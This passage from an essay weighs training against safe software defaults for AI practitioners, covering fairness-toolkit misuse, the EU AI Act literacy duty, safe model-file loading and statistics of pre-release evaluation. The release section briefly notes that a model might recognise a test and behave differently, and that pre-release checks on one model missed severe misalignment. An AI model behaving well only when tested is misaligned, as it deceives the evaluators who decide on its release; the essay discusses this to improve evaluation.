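Better data is not quite a default either, because somebody has to collect it. A team that can't get it may have only the correction methods in the paper. The closest equivalent to a safe default would have been software that applied the correction automatically, but no group in the experiment had it.

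### What practitioners report about training

Such experiments are rare. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of *responsible AI*, a term that covers work on fairness, transparency, privacy and safety. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, and only two included a controlled experiment.

Practitioners have become more aware of these issues. One researcher interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and they described a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. But the reviewers attribute much of the growing awareness to regulation and company policy, so the increase isn't evidence that courses work. More than 120 of the studies report that even people assigned to this work often lack expertise or training.

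Some AI practitioners misuse the tools they have. In one study that Deng and colleagues describe, practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked measures to argue that their model was fair. If a biased model had a 10% chance of passing each of ten independent measures, it would have a 65% chance of passing at least one. Real measures overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but a toolkit that produces ten results at once makes this mistake easier. These practitioners needed either to understand the measures or to have a tool that chose a suitable one for them.

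The review also describes earlier studies in which practitioners rarely used fairness checklists in their daily work, and a 2024 study in which data scientists and product managers adapted them to their own projects. Nobody has shown that this change in practice led to fairer models, and some practitioners worry that such documentation is turning into a compliance exercise.

Studies of university courses have mostly measured students' attitudes. *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (2025) found that students who had received some ethics education valued it slightly more (β = 0.11). The link with valuing marginalised people's perspectives was weaker and not quite significant. Both are correlations, and students who already care about ethics may choose more ethics education.

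Students may also learn ethical theories without using them. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), a paper on how computer science students look for jobs, describes an earlier study in which few students on a computing ethics course referred to the theories they had studied when they explained their decisions. The paper also discusses *ethical fading*, in which people make unethical choices while believing that they are upholding their principles. A developer who doesn't notice that a choice raises an ethical question will not apply what she learned, just as an employee who isn't thinking about phishing doesn't check a link.

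Courses might matter most by influencing which careers people choose, but this effect is easy to misjudge. If 60% of the graduates of an AI safety programme later work on safety, the programme may have had little to do with it, since people probably applied because they already wanted such work. A programme with more good applicants than places could choose among the borderline ones by lottery, then compare the jobs of those it admitted and those it didn't three years later. It would still need to find out whether those who entered the field did useful work.

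### The AI literacy duty in Europe

The European Union has made AI education a legal duty without waiting for such evidence. Article 4 of its AI Act applies to *providers*, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and to *deployers*, which use them for professional purposes. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Publishes Q&A on AI Literacy* (2025), the duty took effect on 2 February 2025, but national authorities were due to start enforcing it only on 3 August 2026. Ten days before enforcement was due to start, the EU published an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that softened the duty.

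The law firm Osborne Clarke shows the old and new wording of the AI literacy requirement in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Companies originally had to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate AI systems for them. AI literacy here means the skills and understanding to make informed decisions about using AI and to be aware of its opportunities and risks. Companies now only have to take measures that support the development of AI literacy, and don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

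The European Commission had wanted to go further and make itself and the member states, rather than companies, responsible for promoting AI literacy. The final text is a compromise. According to A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it rejects the purely voluntary model favoured by the Council, which represents national governments, but is less prescriptive than the European Parliament's version.

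The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) justifies the change by arguing that strict obligations don't suit every company and especially burden small ones. That explanation does not address whether the original duty changed what anybody knew or did. Evidence on this is hard to find, and the duty has had little time under active enforcement to produce any.

The duty is also hard to check. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) examined 12 tools that help companies work out whether they comply with the Act. Ten covered the list of prohibited uses, but only half covered the literacy duty in Article 4. The study suggests this may be because the duty applies to the whole organisation, while the tools assess individual systems.

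Like the security rules that require awareness training, Article 4 concerns what an employer provides, so a company could probably meet it without anyone working more safely. The amended law now requires the Commission to publish practical examples of how to comply. The Commission could use these to favour forms of training tested against a control group.

### Loading a model file

The lesson from phishing applies more to some of a practitioner's decisions than to others. When a developer loads a popular model she has downloaded, the safe choice is restricted loading. This usually has no drawbacks for her, and her software can instantly check whether the restriction is on.

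PyTorch's default now makes this choice for her. A course could teach her to make it herself, but she would have to remember to do so every time. The comparison with phishing works well here, and the case for a default is perhaps even stronger, because nobody is phoning to persuade her to turn it off.

She needs some knowledge only when a file fails to load. Then she has to decide whether to trust its source, look for a copy in the safer format or turn the restriction off. An error message could explain these options in a few lines.

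### Deciding whether to release a model

Suppose instead that her company must decide whether to release a model that can operate a computer. One danger is that the model will break into other systems to finish a job. The evaluation team gives it 50 tasks in which breaking in would help, and it behaves well in all 50.

A model that misbehaved 5.8% of the time would still have a 5% chance of passing all 50 tests, because 0.942^50 is about 0.05. The team therefore can't rule out a rate of nearly 6%, which would mean about 580 break-ins in 10,000 similar tasks. To lower that limit to 0.1%, the team would need about 3,000 tests with no misbehaviour. Evaluation software could show this upper limit beside every score by default, so that nobody reads "0 out of 50" as proof that the risk is zero.

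However, the calculation assumes that the test tasks resemble real ones and that the model behaves the same way in both. The model might recognise a test, or the team might have left out the kind of task that causes trouble. The team cannot find out from any setting whether either has happened. Anthropic's pre-release checks on Claude Mythos 5, for example, missed severe misalignment.

Even if everyone trusted the tests, the company would still have to decide how much risk to accept in return for the model's benefits. Reasonable people will disagree about that, and a default would merely apply one person's answer to everybody.

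The company can still set parts of the process in advance. It can require the team to write down, before testing, which results would stop the release, and ask outsiders to look for weaknesses in the tests. Like the payment rule for changed bank details, these measures make a careless decision less likely, but choosing the tests and interpreting the results still take skill. A required signature can also become a formality, much as permission prompts did in Claude Code.

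### Testing the comparison point by point

| Question | Phishing at work | Loading a model file | Deciding on a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do experts agree on the safe choice? | Mostly | Yes | Often not |
| Is it cheap? | A security key is fairly cheap to use; a strict filter is not | Yes, unless the file fails to load | No, delay can be very expensive |
| Can software check it? | It can check a web address, but not a caller's story | Yes | Only parts of it, such as the number of tests |
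| Is there a frequent outcome to count? | Clicks and stolen accounts | Settings and file formats, but rarely infections | Hardly any |
| Can the people it constrains remove it? | Often not, if the employer controls it | Yes, with a short addition to the code | Yes, if the company makes its own rules |
| Does whoever sets it have a reason to leave it out? | Sometimes, because staff complain | Sometimes, because existing code stops working | Yes, because the company earns money from the release |

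Practitioners disagree about values as well as about individual releases. Deng and colleagues compared four surveys of which values practitioners consider most important. Privacy ranked first in all four, but fairness and transparency ranked fairly high in two and lower in the other two. In one of the surveys, members of the public gave more weight to safety and privacy than practitioners did. Any default a toolmaker chose would therefore put some people's priorities ahead of others'.

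If a shared default is wrong, everyone who keeps it makes the same mistake. When people judge independently, their errors can partly cancel out. Cowgill and colleagues found that two male programmers tended to make similar prediction errors, and that averaging the predictions of a man and a woman gave better results. This matters little for loading a file, where the right answer is known, but it is a good reason to have several people with different backgrounds examine an evaluation.

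Both teaching and defaults are hard to evaluate because seriously harmful releases are rare, and when one happens it is hard to tell whether better training or a stricter rule would have prevented it. Researchers could instead run a test similar to simulated phishing, in which they write realistic evaluation reports, plant a serious flaw in some of them, and ask evaluators whether each report supports release. They could compare the two approaches directly by randomly assigning evaluators to receive a course, an automatic checking tool, both or neither. They would need about 90 people in each group they compare to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 70% in the share who spot the flaw. They should also count how often people reject sound reports, since someone who rejects every report would appear to spot every flaw.

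AI developers can also remove defaults more easily than office workers can, because they write code. If a safety setting gets in the way of an experiment, they may turn it off. An employer could lock the setting, but researchers sometimes have good reasons for an exception, such as studying a malicious model file. A developer who knows what the setting protects against can at least move the experiment to an isolated computer before turning the setting off.

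The last row of the table describes the hardest problem for a tools-first approach to releases. An employer that requires security keys usually gains from stopping break-ins. A company that sets strict rules for its own releases may lose sales to a competitor, while other people bear much of the harm if a model misbehaves. Better tools don't remove that conflict of interest, so regulators, customers or the company's own staff have to push for stricter rules, and they need to understand evaluations well enough to know what to ask for.

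### Tools first or education first

Kern argued for putting tools first in software security. The same argument for AI is that a course reaches only those who take it, must be repeated for new staff and wears off, while a change to a popular library reaches everyone who installs the new version. Such a change also protects people who don't care about safety or who let a coding agent write their code. The experiment by Cowgill and colleagues supports this view, because better data reduced bias without any teaching, while most engineers ignored the guidance.

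This argument is convincing when someone has already worked out the safe setting. For new risks, the safe setting may still be unknown, and building a poor one into a tool could give thousands of people false confidence.

Many of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed recommend more education instead, both at university and on the job. In one, Rismani and Moon drew on interviews with experts to list the skills that different responsible AI roles require, and argued for courses that teach them. In another, Madaio and others recommended mentoring and peer learning groups for practitioners. The misused fairness toolkits show why these researchers don't expect tools to be enough.

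Another argument for education is that somebody has to build the safe tools. This is an inference, because none of these studies measured it. Suppose a course leads one of its 1,000 students to design a file format that protects a million developers, but changes nothing for the other 999. A trial that measured the average student's behaviour would probably find no effect, yet the course could be worth far more than one that made all 1,000 slightly more careful. Trials of phishing training can't settle this, because an office worker who learns to recognise a fake parcel notice is unlikely to go on to redesign the mail system.

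The argument supports funding specialist programmes and research posts, not a yearly video for all staff, because people who design secure formats need years of technical study. Some of them would have become specialists without these programmes. If the purpose is to create demand for safer defaults, a short course for managers and buyers might achieve more than a long one for engineers.

Education also can't help much if nobody listens to the people who have it. McNamara and colleagues recount that Volkswagen engineers objected to the cheating software, but took their concerns to management, not the authorities. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* cites research in which engineers identified ethical problems elsewhere in the AI supply chain but often had no power to deal with them. More than 120 of the 161 studies reviewed by Deng and colleagues mention that companies give responsible AI work lower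 priority than other AI development. So a company that trains its evaluators also has to decide whether they can delay a release, and what happens when a manager disagrees with them.
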